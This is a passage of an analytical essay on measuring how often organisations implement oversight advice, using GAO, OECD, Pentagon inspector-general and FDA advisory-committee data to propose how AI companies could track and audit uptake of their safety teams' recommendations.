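|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 381 | 18 | 11 | 5% |
| Second | 265 | 39 | 14 | 18% |
| Third | 252 | 52 | 4 | 34% |
| Fourth | 158 | 84 | 54 | 64% |

In the first row, the department implemented 18 of 381 recommendations, or 5%, and 92% remained open. This row also includes the fiscal year in which GAO issued the advice. In the second row, the department implemented 39 of 265, or 15%. Applying that 15% to the 92% still open adds nearly 14 points and brings the total implemented to 18%. The later rows continue in the same way.

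Evaluators can also use the table to forecast the four-year rate for a partly complete cohort. By September 2009, the department had implemented 169 of the 393 recommendations from fiscal year 2006, and 196 were still open. The fourth row shows that it implemented 53% of the recommendations open at the start of the year. If it did the same with those 196, the four-year rate would be about 70%.

A recommendation closed without implementation should count as a permanent failure. Standard survival software may instead treat it as censored, as if it could still have been implemented later. With the defence figures, that mistake would raise the four-year estimate from 64% to about 70%.

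In the fourth year in the table, GAO closed 138 of the 158 open recommendations, after closing only about a fifth of the open ones in each of the two previous age groups. Four years was also the point at which those recommendations counted towards GAO's implementation rate. The deadline may have led the department to finish its work, or GAO's staff to collect the evidence and close recommendations they no longer expected to be implemented. The 54 recommendations closed without implementation suggest that at least some of the closures were GAO clearing its backlog. An AI company should expect a similar rush at the end of its own window, and its auditors should re-check more of the closures from those weeks.

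All these estimates assume that the company will treat new advice as it treated earlier advice. A change of chief executive could make the estimates useless, so the company should always label them as forecasts and replace them with the final rate when it is due.

### What the rate leaves out

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, examined the measure while helping Chile's national audit office. The office had found that public bodies addressed, on average, half of the observations in its compliance audits between 2015 and 2020. The OECD's *Enhancing the Oversight Impact of Chile’s Supreme Audit Institution* calls the implementation rate a good proxy for the immediate uptake of audit reports but lists several drawbacks.

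The kind of audit affects the uptake rate. Financial and compliance audits usually find procedural faults that are easy to identify and follow up, while performance audits lead to policy recommendations that are harder to track. Comparing two AI companies' rates would therefore be unfair if one safety team mostly asked for missing paperwork and the other asked for changes to how the company decides on launches.

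The rate also doesn't account for how important each recommendation is or how difficult it is to carry out, so an agency could implement the same percentage every year while the value of the work rose or fell enormously. For example, only about 4% of the GAO recommendations that agencies have implemented since 2001 produced measurable financial benefits, but GAO identified 915 such benefits worth $808.8 billion in total. Many of the other recommendations improved public safety or services in ways that are hard to measure in dollars.

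The rate also misses problems that organisations fix during an audit, unless the register includes them. Wider effects are harder to count. For example, a product manager might abandon a dangerous feature because the safety team would obviously object, and the register would not record it.

Finally, the OECD points out that the advice may be poor. Implementing a bad recommendation may not improve anything, and rejecting it may be the right decision. An uptake rate of 100% is therefore not ideal, because it could mean that executives defer to their safety staff even when the staff are wrong.

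The OECD also mentions the difficulty of knowing what would have happened without the audit, which no version of the rate can solve.

### How people can raise the rate without following more advice

If a company sets a target for uptake, executives will want to meet it, and so will safety staff who need to show that their work is useful. The easiest way to meet the target is to change the recommendations.

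**Asking for easy things.** Suppose the safety staff in the invented company add 20 requests for work the product team has already scheduled, and the team completes them all. The rate rises from 65% to 77%, although the company has done nothing extra. The register would show a jump in the share of recommendations marked as already planned, and executives accepting most of the new ones within hours. The company can reveal this inflation by publishing a separate rate for contested recommendations, which ask for something management was not already planning to do.

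Safety staff could raise the uptake rate by splitting one request into several. A recommendation to introduce a new incident procedure could become three: to draft it, approve it and send it to staff. If they did this with five of the 26 implemented recommendations, the company would have implemented 36 out of 50, or 72%. The OECD describes a related habit among auditors, who may try to find many faults because they believe their superiors expect it. Splitting would show up as more recommendations per test report, with several closed on the same day by the same manager. Separate actions need separate entries, but the company can group the entries by the problem they address and also report how many problems it dealt with completely.

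Vague recommendations tend to be closed quickly. A manager can satisfy "consider stronger monitoring" by holding a meeting, and the evidence is usually a memo instead of a test result. An auditor who re-checks such a recommendation often can't tell whether the company did what the adviser wanted. The company should therefore publish how many closed recommendations the auditors re-checked and how many failed the re-check.

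People can also change a recommendation's priority label. In May 2025 the Department of Defense had 79 priority recommendations from GAO, and by the summer of 2026 it had 53. According to GAO, the department had implemented 17 of the original 79, while GAO had removed the priority label from another 16 and added seven new priority recommendations. GAO may have had good reasons, but removing labels shortened the list almost as much as the department's work did. An AI company should calculate its rate for severe recommendations using the adviser's original ratings, and state how many ratings later changed.

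The most damaging response to a target would be to stop giving difficult advice. GAO partly guards against this by also setting a target for the share of its new reports that contain recommendations. In fiscal year 2026 that share was 59%, just under the 60% target. GAO published 663 reports and other products that year, eight fewer than the year before, but made 36% fewer recommendations. This is not evidence of manipulation, and the reports may have covered different subjects. But if GAO dropped its most difficult requests, the uptake rate would rise, and nobody would see the effect until the five-year result for those recommendations is due in 2031.

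A company can watch for the same thing by reporting the number of recommendations per launch. It should also not tie anyone's bonus to the uptake rate, because that would give executives a reason to press for weaker advice and safety staff a reason to provide it.

### The figures to publish together

No single rate avoids all of these problems, so a company should publish a few figures for each cohort. Most should be counts, so that readers can work out the percentages themselves and see how small the numbers are. The table continues the invented example, with some details added.

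| Figure | Invented company |
|---|---|
| Recommendations issued | 40, connected with three launches |
| Responses | 34 accepted, 6 rejected, none unanswered |
| Fully implemented within 12 months | 26 of 40 |
| The same figure for the previous cohort | 22 of 38 |
| Severe recommendations implemented, using the original ratings | 3 of 10; staff later lowered one rating |
| Release recommendations completed before launch | 5 of 12 |
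| Contested recommendations implemented | 10 of 22 |
| Closed as not implemented | 4, all because the company launched without acting on them |
| Open after 12 months | 10, of which 3 are partly implemented and 6 are severe |
| Closures re-checked by auditors | 13; one failed, and the 26 above excludes it |

The invented company implemented 16 of the 18 recommendations that matched its existing plans, but fewer than half of the contested ones. Directors who saw only the 65% uptake rate would miss that difference and would not know that six severe problems were still unresolved after a year. The table gives them a reason to ask for those six entries by name.

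## Which recommendations go unimplemented

Most of the evidence about which kinds of recommendations go unimplemented comes from GAO, because it has recorded the outcomes of tens of thousands of them. In the largest study of those records, *Accountability quantified* (2015), the consulting firm Deloitte used software to sort more than 40,000 recommendations by their wording and compared how often agencies had implemented each kind.

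Agencies had implemented 81% of the congressional watchdog's recommendations. The rate was 91% for information security, and 87% each for information technology, education and equal opportunity. The Washington Examiner's *Congressional watchdog’s recommendations usually followed, Deloitte says* reports that recommendations were implemented less often if they concerned data, health care or transport, or if several agencies had to act. Those that mentioned high-ranking officials or Congress were among the least likely to be implemented. Deloitte announced rates for the four best subjects but not for the weak ones, so it is hard to tell how much lower those were.

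The software could detect that a recommendation mentioned a senior official, but not why the agency failed to carry it out. Health care recommendations may be implemented less often because they cost more or involve more organisations, or for some other reason. The study also relies on GAO's own decisions about what counts as implemented. Government Executive's *Agencies Actually Pay Attention to Most GAO Recommendations* compared Deloitte's 81% with the 79% that GAO had reported for fiscal year 2013, but the match is weak confirmation because both figures depend on GAO's judgements.

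A harder problem is that GAO chooses what to recommend. The federal employees' newsletter FEDweek reported that the implementation rate varied little over 25 years, from 76% in 1992 to 86% in 2001, and was about 78% in 2008. Deloitte suspected that GAO sometimes issued recommendations it expected agencies to accept. Daniel Byler, who co-wrote the study, made the same guess in GovLoop's *What's The Government's GPA?*. If they are right, GAO never issued some of the most difficult advice, and the study underestimates how often agencies would have ignored such advice.

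Deloitte also had no measure of each recommendation's importance. William Eggers, another co-author, later suggested that GAO score each recommendation so that readers could distinguish major items from "nice-to-have" ones (Lincoln Network's *How Can Congress Improve GAO’s Performance?* (2021)). When the Washington Examiner searched for unimplemented recommendations, it found some from a 1996 report warning that terrorists might target domestic airliners. Each of those counts the same in the 81% figure as a request for better paperwork.

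### When several organisations have to act

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* (2026) also attributes GAO's failure to meet its 80% target partly to problems shared between agencies. This is GAO's opinion about its own missed target. Separate implementation rates for recommendations made to one agency and to several would make this explanation more convincing.

GAO (2025) found that OMB had not fully implemented 18 of the 61 recommendations GAO had made to it on how the government sets and reports its goals, and 15 of those 18 concerned issues that cut across agencies. GAO had closed all 53 of the recommendations it made to other agencies on the same subject. This fits the idea that shared work is harder, but OMB may also respond less well to recommendations than other agencies do. It would help to know how many of the 43 recommendations that OMB did implement also cut across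 agencies.

However, many of GAO's recommendations on duplication and overlap require agencies to coordinate, and GAO reports that agencies and Congress had fully addressed 72% of the whole set by March 2026. The oldest date from 2011, so agencies had up to 15 years to act. Recommendations that require coordination may therefore be slow to implement more often than they are impossible.

Two departments can also leave a problem unsolved even when both would benefit from fixing it. In July 2026, GAO was still urging the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs to look for more ways to share health care resources. It estimated that this could save tens of millions of dollars a year.

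But some recommendations to a single department take just as long to implement. In 2016 GAO reported that student loan borrowers, especially those in the Pacific time zone, had trouble reaching the call centres of the companies that manage their loans. It recommended that the Department of Education set a minimum standard for the centres' opening hours. The department did so in October 2024, and disagreement between agencies does not explain the eight-year delay.

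### Agreeing without acting

For years, the Defense Department has implemented a smaller share of GAO's recommendations than the government as a whole has. The figures come from GAO's 2019 report to Congress and its letters to the department in 2020, 2023 and 2026.

| Date of the department's figure | Defense Department | Government as a whole |
|---|---:|---:|
| November 2018 | 67% | 77% |
| May 2020 | 64% | 77% |
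| November 2022 | 63% | 77% |
| January 2026 | 67% | 77% |

The rise to 67% in 2026 may not be an improvement, because GAO had by then started allowing five years instead of four for recommendations to be implemented. The gap between the Defense Department and other agencies is also wider than it looks, because the government-wide rate includes the department. If the department received a fifth of all recommendations, the rate for everyone else would be almost 80%.

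The Pentagon had agreed with most of the GAO recommendations it left open, which suggests that disagreement is not the main reason for its backlog. GAO reported that 546 unclassified recommendations from fiscal years 2014 to 2017 were still open in September 2018. The department had agreed with 359 of them (66%), partly agreed with 137 (25%) and disagreed with 50 (9%).

An initial rejection may still be a warning sign, depending on how the department first responded to the 464 recommendations it did implement. If it had at first rejected 2% of those (nine), it would have implemented nine of 59 rejected recommendations (15%) and 48% of the others, and rejection would be a strong warning sign. If it had at first rejected 10% of the 464, it would have implemented 48% of the rejected recommendations and 46% of the others, and rejection would not help predict implementation. Both calculations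 are rough, because they leave out 63 recommendations that GAO closed as not implemented and because the 464 include classified ones. A company whose register keeps the original responses could do this calculation properly.

According to GAO, the Justice Department eventually carried out all three of the recommendations on face recognition that it had rejected. This shows that an agency can change its mind, but three recommendations from one report are far too few to estimate how often agencies do.

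The Pentagon and GAO also count open recommendations differently. Government Executive's *Pentagon Behind in Taking Action on Watchdog's Recommendations* (2019) reported that the department listed 407 for 2014 to 2017, while GAO counted 550. The department's headquarters staff used different criteria to decide when a recommendation was resolved. The Pentagon may therefore consider some recommendations finished that GAO considers accepted but not carried out.

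For the same period as the Pentagon's latest 67%, NASA's rate was 72%, according to a GAO letter quoted by NASA Watch (2026), and the Department of Homeland Security's was 86%, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Homeland Security consists of several large agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, so having many separate units evidently doesn't necessarily lead to a low rate.

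Eggers expected large differences between agencies in Deloitte's data and was surprised not to find them. The 19-point gap between Homeland Security and Defense covers only one year of recommendations, whereas Deloitte combined decades of them. Agencies also receive different kinds of recommendations, and one about a nuclear missile programme may take longer to implement than one about a software inventory, even if both departments are equally willing.

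### Advice to those at the top

GAO also makes recommendations to Congress, which usually has to pass a law to carry them out. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) lists 277 that were open on 9 April 2026. GAO has made over 1,150 since 2000 and closed nearly 80% of them.

The figure for Congress is close to the 77% for agencies, but it also counts recommendations that GAO closed because circumstances had changed, and the oldest had more than 25 years to be resolved. The age of the open recommendations is a better comparison. Of those awaiting action by Congress, 56% were more than five years old. On GAO's wider list of open recommendations in March 2024, only 24% were more than four years old.

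Congress fully addressed 11 recommendations in the year or so after GAO's previous report in May 2025. At that pace, it would need about 25 years to clear the current list of 277, even if GAO never added to it. Members of the current and previous Congresses had introduced bills that would fully or partly address 103 of them, but most bills never become law.

These numbers fit Deloitte's finding that advice involving Congress or senior officials is less likely to be implemented. This may be because auditors tend to send senior people the problems that nobody lower down can solve, rather than because powerful people ignore advice. Congress also needs a majority for each change, while an agency head can often just issue an order.

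FEDweek reported that the Defense Department had implemented 26% of the 68 priority recommendations GAO made to it in fiscal years 2014 to 2017, compared with 41% of all GAO's recommendations to it from those years. The comparison is unfair to the department because GAO reserves the priority label for recommendations that agencies have not yet implemented. An important recommendation that the department carried out quickly might never have received the label.

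Using the original severity ratings in an AI company's register would avoid this problem. Researchers could then tell whether executives neglect warnings that staff already consider severe, or whether staff only call them severe afterwards.

### Cost, and who has to pay

Several of the oldest recommendations to Congress would save the government money. Between 2012 and 2017, GAO published four reports suggesting ways to cut the cost of government-subsidised crop insurance. It estimated that three of the proposals would each save at least a billion dollars. The recommendations in all four reports were still open in April 2026, and GAO had found no bill in the current Congress that would address any of them.

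The savings would come from farmers and insurance companies, who have good reason to oppose the changes. Hospitals may also have good reason to oppose a proposal to equalise what Medicare pays for office visits in different places, because they would lose revenue. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the proposal could save $156.9 billion over ten years. These cases suggest that who bears the cost matters more than the total cost in whether a recommendation is implemented, although a few examples cannot show how often this happens.

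Cost doesn't explain every unimplemented recommendation. The oldest open recommendation to Congress, from 2001, is that it consider commissioning an expert study of how the government could organise food safety oversight. Such a study would cost very little by federal standards.

Persistence has sometimes worked even when a lot of money was involved. Starting in 2002, GAO urged the Department of Health and Human Services to check more carefully that states' experiments with Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, would not increase federal spending. The department changed its policy in 2022, and GAO calculated that this saved $15.7 billion in one year. GAO also asked Congress in 2008 to require a better review of these experiments, and Congress did so in July 2025.

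Chile's public bodies addressed only about half of the observations in their compliance audits, although the OECD considers such faults relatively easy to follow up. This figure is not comparable with GAO's 77%, because an observation is a fault the auditors found and not necessarily a specific request. It is also an average, and if the auditors calculated it body by body, a small town council counts as much as a large ministry.

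When hospitals investigate a serious error, they often grade the proposed actions by how reliably each should prevent a repeat, which is also a useful way to think about difficulty. Redesigning a connector so that a nurse can't attach it to the wrong tube is a strong action, while retraining the nurses or putting up a reminder is a weak one because it depends on tired people remembering what to do.

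The grades measure how well an action should work, not how often hospitals carry it out. But a redesign usually needs money, engineers and several departments, while a manager can organise a training session alone. A hospital could therefore complete most of its actions and leave the dangerous equipment unchanged. An AI company could likewise remind staff to check the safety filter before each launch instead of changing its release software to block a model's release until the filter passes its test. The company should record which type of action each recommendation involves, or both types will count equally towards its uptake rate.

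### Owners, wording and new leaders

When a recommendation goes unimplemented, auditors often blame the lack of a responsible person, vague advice or a change of leadership. All three explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence for them.

In 2022 GAO found that the US Navy wanted to use sensors and data to predict when equipment would need maintenance, but lacked comprehensive plans and had not decided which office was responsible. GAO recommended fixing both problems, and by fiscal year 2025 the Navy had written the plans and named the office. The case shows that an organisation can assign an owner to neglected work within a few years. Testing whether recommendations go unimplemented because they lack an owner would require comparing ones that had owners from the start with similar ones that did not.

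Eggers suggested that GAO give agencies more specific roadmaps when its recommendations concern data, several agencies or senior officials. He also proposed a target date for each recommendation. These ideas are sensible, but Deloitte did not test them. GAO's records may be poorly suited to testing them, because its standards already require specific recommendations and few vague ones should survive editing. An AI company's recommendations would vary more in specificity. Vague ones might even have a higher uptake rate there, because they are easy to close.

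A change of leadership can stall individual recommendations, as the presidential order did with Homeland Security's guidance on AI risks. But the government-wide implementation rate stayed between 76% and 86% from 1983 to 2008, under four presidents. Civil servants do most of the work and usually stay when a president leaves. In an AI company, a new chief executive or a reorganised safety team could affect a much larger share of the open recommendations at once.

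### Whether following up helps

The most encouraging numbers on follow-up come from the Defense Department's inspector general. In July 2017 that office published its first compendium of open recommendations, which listed 1,298. Several parts of the department then began to meet regularly with the inspector general's staff to discuss what remained to be done on each recommendation. DoD OIG (2018) reported that the office had since closed 421 of them, or 32%.

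The inspector general credits the meetings and other efforts to improve communication, but there was no comparison group, and the department would have finished some of the work anyway. In some cases officials only had to supply documents, perhaps for work they had already done, much as the FBI did when it finally sent GAO its test results. Even so, finding out that a problem is already fixed is useful. The number of open recommendations still rose to 1,558 by 31 March 2018, because the inspector general had added about 680.

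Aikins surveyed local government audit executives and found that they believe follow-up matters. The inspector general's closures are stronger evidence because they are based on records of each recommendation rather than on opinions, although the inspector general's office itself decided which recommendations to close.

Issuing more recommendations on a subject does not seem to make each one more likely to be implemented. Deloitte found that an agency was no more likely to implement a recommendation on information systems if it received 500 of them than if it received 100. This finding concerns the number of recommendations in a category, so reminding someone about one unanswered request might still help. Subjects that attract hundreds of recommendations may also have the problems that are hardest to fix, which would hide any benefit from the extra attention.

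Pressure from Congress may be declining. GAO's senior staff testified at 46 hearings in fiscal year 2025, down from 60 the year before, partly because committees held fewer hearings. This drop could not have had much effect on the 77% implementation rate for 2025, because agencies had already had several years to work on those recommendations. If hearings lead agencies to implement more recommendations, the rates for later years should fall.

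GAO now meets with agency officials to identify why they are slow to act on its recommendations. If it recorded the cause of each delay and published the totals, researchers would no longer have to infer the causes by looking at which subjects have low implementation rates.

### Predictions for AI companies

The following predictions apply this evidence to AI companies. None has been tested there, and some could be wrong because AI companies differ from government agencies.

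| Prediction | Support from existing evidence | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies carry out advice to delay a launch less often than advice to add documentation | Weak. It follows mainly from who bears the cost | Rates for both kinds, comparing only contested recommendations of similar severity |
| Advice that needs several teams takes longer than advice one team can carry out | Moderate. Deloitte's study and OMB's record agree, but the work on duplication shows that shared tasks often succeed eventually | The number of teams involved in each recommendation, and the date they finished |
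| Executives have accepted most of the standing recommendations that are overdue | Moderate. This was true of the Pentagon's backlog | The original response to each overdue recommendation |
| Executives later reverse some rejections of standing recommendations, but very few rejections of release recommendations before the launch | Weak. The Justice Department's reversals took years | The dates of each rejection, reversal and launch |
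| Advice that only the chief executive can act on does worse than advice to a product manager | Moderate for the pattern, weak for the reason | The rank of the addressee, with the severity and difficulty of the request |
| More recommendations lapse after a safety team is reorganised | Weak. It rests on individual cases | Completion rates for teams that changed and teams that did not |
| Regular meetings about open recommendations lead to more closures | Moderate. The inspector general's closures had no comparison group | Closures in divisions that start the meetings early and divisions that start later |

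The prediction about launch delays needs the most explanation. A delay immediately sets back the product team and may let a competitor release first, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Writing a new document takes someone a few days. Deloitte found that a related kind of recommendation, about the Government Performance and Results Act, had a success rate 2% higher than others, although people had expected it to be harder to carry out. The difference is small, and the act, which requires agencies to set goals and report on them, involves more than paperwork.

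OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks, so AI companies do not refuse every delay. The prediction is that they grant contested requests for delay less often than contested requests for documentation. Including uncontested requests would distort the comparison, because product teams usually expect to write some documentation anyway.

Analysts should also sort the recommendations by type before anyone knows the outcomes, because an analyst who knew that a company had refused a request might be more inclined to label it a request for delay. Some recommendations could fit more than one type. "Finish the biology tests before launch" could be a request for testing, delay, or both, so two people could sort the same entries separately and report how often they agreed.

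Even with good records, one company may not have enough recommendations to test these predictions. A standard formula gives the number needed in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between their rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

***n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates. If a company carried out 80% of its documentation requests and 50% of its requests for delay, it would need about 39 of each to detect the difference. If the rates were 80% and 65%, it would need about 138 of each. If it received ten of each kind a year, detecting the larger difference would take about four years and the smaller one about 14. By then the company would probably have changed its models, executives and rules several times.

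Five companies of that size could pool enough cases to detect the larger difference in less than a year, and the smaller one in less than three. They would have to use the same definitions of a delay, a severe risk and a completed recommendation, but they could share the counts without sharing the text of any recommendation.

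## Testing whether the advice changed the decision

A company can follow nearly all of its safety staff's recommendations without changing its plans. Suppose the staff make 50 release recommendations over two years. Forty ask for things already in the product teams' launch plans, and the company follows all 40. The other ten are contested, and the company follows three.

| Recommendations | Issued | Followed | Rate |
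|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matched management's existing plan | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Contested | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All | 50 | 43 | 86% |

The company followed 86% of its safety advice, but that figure measures agreement between the safety staff and management. It would still have been 80% if the company had refused all ten contested requests.

The 30% is a better guide to influence, but product teams also change their plans for other reasons, such as a late component or a competitor's setback. Suppose they made a similar change to one in ten comparable items on which the safety staff gave no advice. Then one of the ten contested plans would probably have changed anyway, and the advice would account for about two of the three changes. This estimate is rough because ten cases are very few, and because the safety staff presumably comment on the riskiest items, which teams may be more or less willing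 to change than the rest.

The advice may also have mattered in some of the 40 cases where everyone agreed. Teams drop planned safeguards when a deadline approaches, and a written recommendation makes that harder. If teams usually drop one planned safeguard in ten, the recommendations may have saved about four. A company could check this by comparing how often teams keep planned safeguards until launch when a recommendation supports them and when none does.

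### Advice that leaves nothing to count

Safety staff can also have a lot of influence without making a formal recommendation. Suppose an engineer planning a voice feature asks a tester whether the safety filter can handle speech. The tester says it can't, so the engineer drops the feature before anyone writes a launch plan. Safety staff then never need to formally recommend against it.

Good advisers probably do this often. The OECD cites a Belgian study in which fluent communication between auditors and the bodies they audited helped explain how much effect the audits had. It also cites a survey in which 27 of 33 respondents from European audit offices based their recommendations on a dialogue with the bodies they audited. An adviser who talks to product teams early may therefore have more influence than one who waits for the final plan, but fewer contested recommendations as evidence of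 that influence.

A count of published recommendations would miss some of GAO's most valuable work. GAO's report for fiscal year 2025 gives five examples of major new financial benefits, and two of them came from work it never published. In one, GAO staff briefed congressional defence committees in person on a classified programme's cost and schedule risks, and the Defense Department's response saved about $4 billion. In the other, GAO analysed the department's unused funds, and the analysis contributed to a $2 billion cut in the department's budget.

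An AI company could let safety staff write a short note when a conversation changes a plan, giving the date, the original idea and what replaced it. The engineer involved would confirm the note in a sentence. This takes a few minutes, but an adviser could claim credit for any idea a team abandoned, and a friendly engineer might not bother to disagree, so the company should keep these notes out of its uptake rate and treat them as leads to investigate.

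### Finding out what management would have done

To identify contested advice, a company needs to know what management intended before hearing the advice. The simplest way to establish this is to have the product lead file a plan before safety testing begins. The plan should give the launch date, who will get access, which safeguards will be running, and which test results would lead the team to change any of these.

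In the invented Heron 2 case, the plan would have listed a 10 March release of the model to both the chat app and outside developers with the old filter, followed by the new filter in April. After Helen Marsh's recommendation, the company made developers wait but still launched the app on 10 March. If the filter passed its test on 14 April, her advice delayed developers' access by five weeks. It did not affect the app's launch or lead to the new filter, which the team was already planning. A single label of "contested" or "already planned" would hide these differences, so the register should record which parts of the plan the recommendation would change.

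Filing the plan might take the product lead a couple of hours per launch. The lead could defeat the method by listing every safeguard anyone might ask for, so that no later request looked contested. The lead could also file a reckless plan with an unrealistically early launch date, then pretend to compromise by accepting the date the team wanted all along. An auditor can compare the filed plan with documents that other people rely on, such as engineers' schedules, bookings for computing capacity and promises to customers. A team is unlikely to falsify all of those to support a misleading plan.

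Plans also change between filing and launch, so the company should keep every dated version. Most document software does this automatically, and the main work is reading the versions, which takes perhaps half a day per launch. If the new filter first appears in the version of 4 March, the day after Marsh's recommendation, that is decent evidence that she influenced the plan. If it already appears in the version of 20 February, she probably didn't, unless she had spoken to the team before then. People can defeat this method by making the real plan in private messages and updating the official document afterwards.

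The order of events doesn't show why a plan changed, so the company needs a log in which anyone who changes the launch date, the access or a safeguard records the reason the same day. Each entry takes a few minutes, but a busy launch may involve dozens of changes, so minor ones should be exempt. The log's weakness is that people can write whatever reason suits them. An executive might credit the safety team to look responsible, or blame a technical delay to avoid admitting that the original plan was dangerous.

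An auditor can test those reasons by interviewing the adviser and the decision-maker separately, within two weeks of the decision, and asking each what would have happened without the recommendation. This method takes the most time: ten contested recommendations would require 20 interviews, which could easily take a week with preparation and notes.

Interviewees may forget what happened or rehearse their answers. The adviser and the executive also have reasons to exaggerate the effect of the advice, since the adviser wants to seem useful and the executive wants to seem willing to listen. The auditor should therefore check the dated plans even if both agree that the recommendation mattered. An adviser who admits that the team was going to delay the launch anyway is more convincing, because the admission goes against their own interest. Engineers who worked on the launch may be better witnesses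 than either, since they know what they were building and when someone told them to stop.

None of these methods separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the test results behind it. An executive who learns that a filter missed 14 dangerous requests out of 200 might delay the launch even if nobody recommended it. For the most serious decisions, the company could give the executive the test results first, ask for a provisional decision in writing, and then share the recommendation. A change between the provisional and final decisions would be good evidence that the recommendation had an effect. This adds perhaps a day to the process, and it fails if the executive can guess the advice or has already discussed it with the safety staff.

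If the executive decides to delay after reading only the test results, the safety team has still been useful, because it ran the tests. The company should record this as influence through evidence. It should not conclude that a testing contractor could replace the team, because someone had to know which tests to run.

### GAO's standard for claiming a benefit

Before GAO claims credit for an improvement in government, its staff write an accomplishment report, which must document a cause-and-effect relationship between GAO's work and the benefit. The agency or Congress must also have completed, or substantially completed, the action that produced the benefit, generally within the previous two fiscal years. Estimates of financial benefits should generally come from outside GAO, and staff must subtract the cost of the action.

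The largest example in the 2025 report concerns emergency loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 GAO reported that the Small Business Administration had too few controls against fraud in its disaster loan programme, and recommended a comprehensive oversight plan. The agency added automated screening, checked applications against tax records, and looked for warnings from its other pandemic programmes. In July 2025 GAO found that the agency had saved $16.6 billion by using these controls to decline ineligible or fraudulent applications. That is more than a quarter of the $62.7 billion in financial benefits GAO claimed for the year.

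Claims of this size go through several reviews. The team's supervisors check the evidence, an economist approves the calculation method, and the head of the team signs a memorandum explaining how the benefit is linked to GAO's work. GAO's quality assurance office must approve claims of about $100 million or more. Two retired GAO employees whom the office has rehired also examine the report for claims of $500 million or more.

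These checks make it unlikely that GAO invents an improvement or claims one that an agency has only promised. The evidence that GAO caused the improvement is weaker. In the loan case, GAO identified a problem, recommended a remedy, and later confirmed that the agency had adopted stronger controls. This makes GAO's influence plausible, but there is no comparison with what the agency would have done without GAO. An agency losing billions of dollars to fraud had other reasons to tighten its controls. It might have made the same changes six months later, in which case GAO deserves credit for only six months of savings.

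GAO also has an interest in finding that its advice changed the decision. It sets itself an annual target for financial benefits, $50 billion in 2025, and tells Congress that it returned about $68 for every dollar it received that year. The dollar estimates come mainly from outsiders, but only GAO staff judge whether GAO caused the benefit. For the Defense Department's unused funds, GAO says Congress made the $2 billion cut "based partly on our analysis", but it lists the full $2 billion as a financial benefit.

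GAO calls its totals conservative because it leaves out benefits that it cannot document as its own. Those omissions lower the totals, but they do not correct any exaggeration in the cases that GAO includes.

An AI safety team would rarely have dollar figures to report, because nobody can reliably estimate the cost of an attack that didn't happen. Its claims would resemble the 1,295 "other benefits" that GAO recorded in 2025, such as better public services and safer operations. GAO requires evidence of cause and effect for these too.

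A company could adapt the accomplishment report by adding management's plan from before the advice, other possible reasons for the change, and space for the decision-maker to dispute the claim. Someone outside the safety team should then rate the evidence for influence as strong, moderate or weak. Most claims would probably get a moderate rating at best, but the ratings would still be more informative than a list of everything the company did after receiving advice.

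### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides some of the best data on agreement between advisers and decision-makers. The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts for advice before it decides whether to approve a drug or medical device, or whether to act on a safety problem. The committee usually votes in public, and the FDA can ignore the result.

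*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA's final action agreed with the committee's advice in 78% of cases. In three-quarters of the disagreements, the FDA was more restrictive than the committee. Disagreement was more likely when the committee was divided and when the question was about a product's safety rather than its approval. The safety result is based on few cases, since only 27 of the meetings dealt with safety actions, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*.

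A later study of prescription drugs found even more agreement. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's actions up to November 2022, and 262 (88%) matched. For new drugs, the study also measured agreement one year after the vote.

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
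|---|---:|---:|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced. Overall agreement barely changed, but the most common kind of disagreement did. After one year, 22 of the 30 disagreements were drugs that the committee supported and the FDA had not approved. By November 2022, 20 of the 25 were drugs that the FDA had approved after the committee voted against them. The median time from a negative vote to approval was 700 days, so in many cases the FDA may have been responding to new evidence rather than overruling its advisers, although it rarely asked them to look at that evidence.

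Agreement of 88% is also less impressive given how many of the drugs the FDA approved. By November 2022 it had approved 162 of the 207, so a committee that voted for every drug without reviewing the evidence would have agreed with it 78% of the time. An AI safety team that approved every launch would agree with the company's decisions at least as often if the company rarely cancels launches.

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict its decision, or the FDA may arrange the committee to favour the decision it wants. A fourth possibility is that the advisers and the FDA read the same clinical trials and independently reach the same conclusion. The agreement rate would look the same in all four cases, but the advice influences the decision only in the first.

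In *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs and Medical Devices*, Lavertu and Weimer (2011) tried to measure influence more directly, using FDA decisions from 1997 to 2006. They found that the FDA was more likely to approve a product, and did so faster, when a larger share of the advisory committee voted for it. We would expect this if the FDA listened to its advisers. But a drug with excellent trial results would win more votes and also get through the FDA's own review faster, so the same pattern could appear even if the votes had no influence.

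Cases in which advisers asked the FDA to wait show much more about the advisers' influence than votes in favour of drugs the FDA liked, and they resemble requests to delay the launch of an AI model. Committees voted to postpone decisions on three cancer treatments until clinical trial results were available. The FDA approved pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer after the results came in, but it approved selinexor and olaparib before their trial results were available, against the committees' advice. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the FDA follows such advice.

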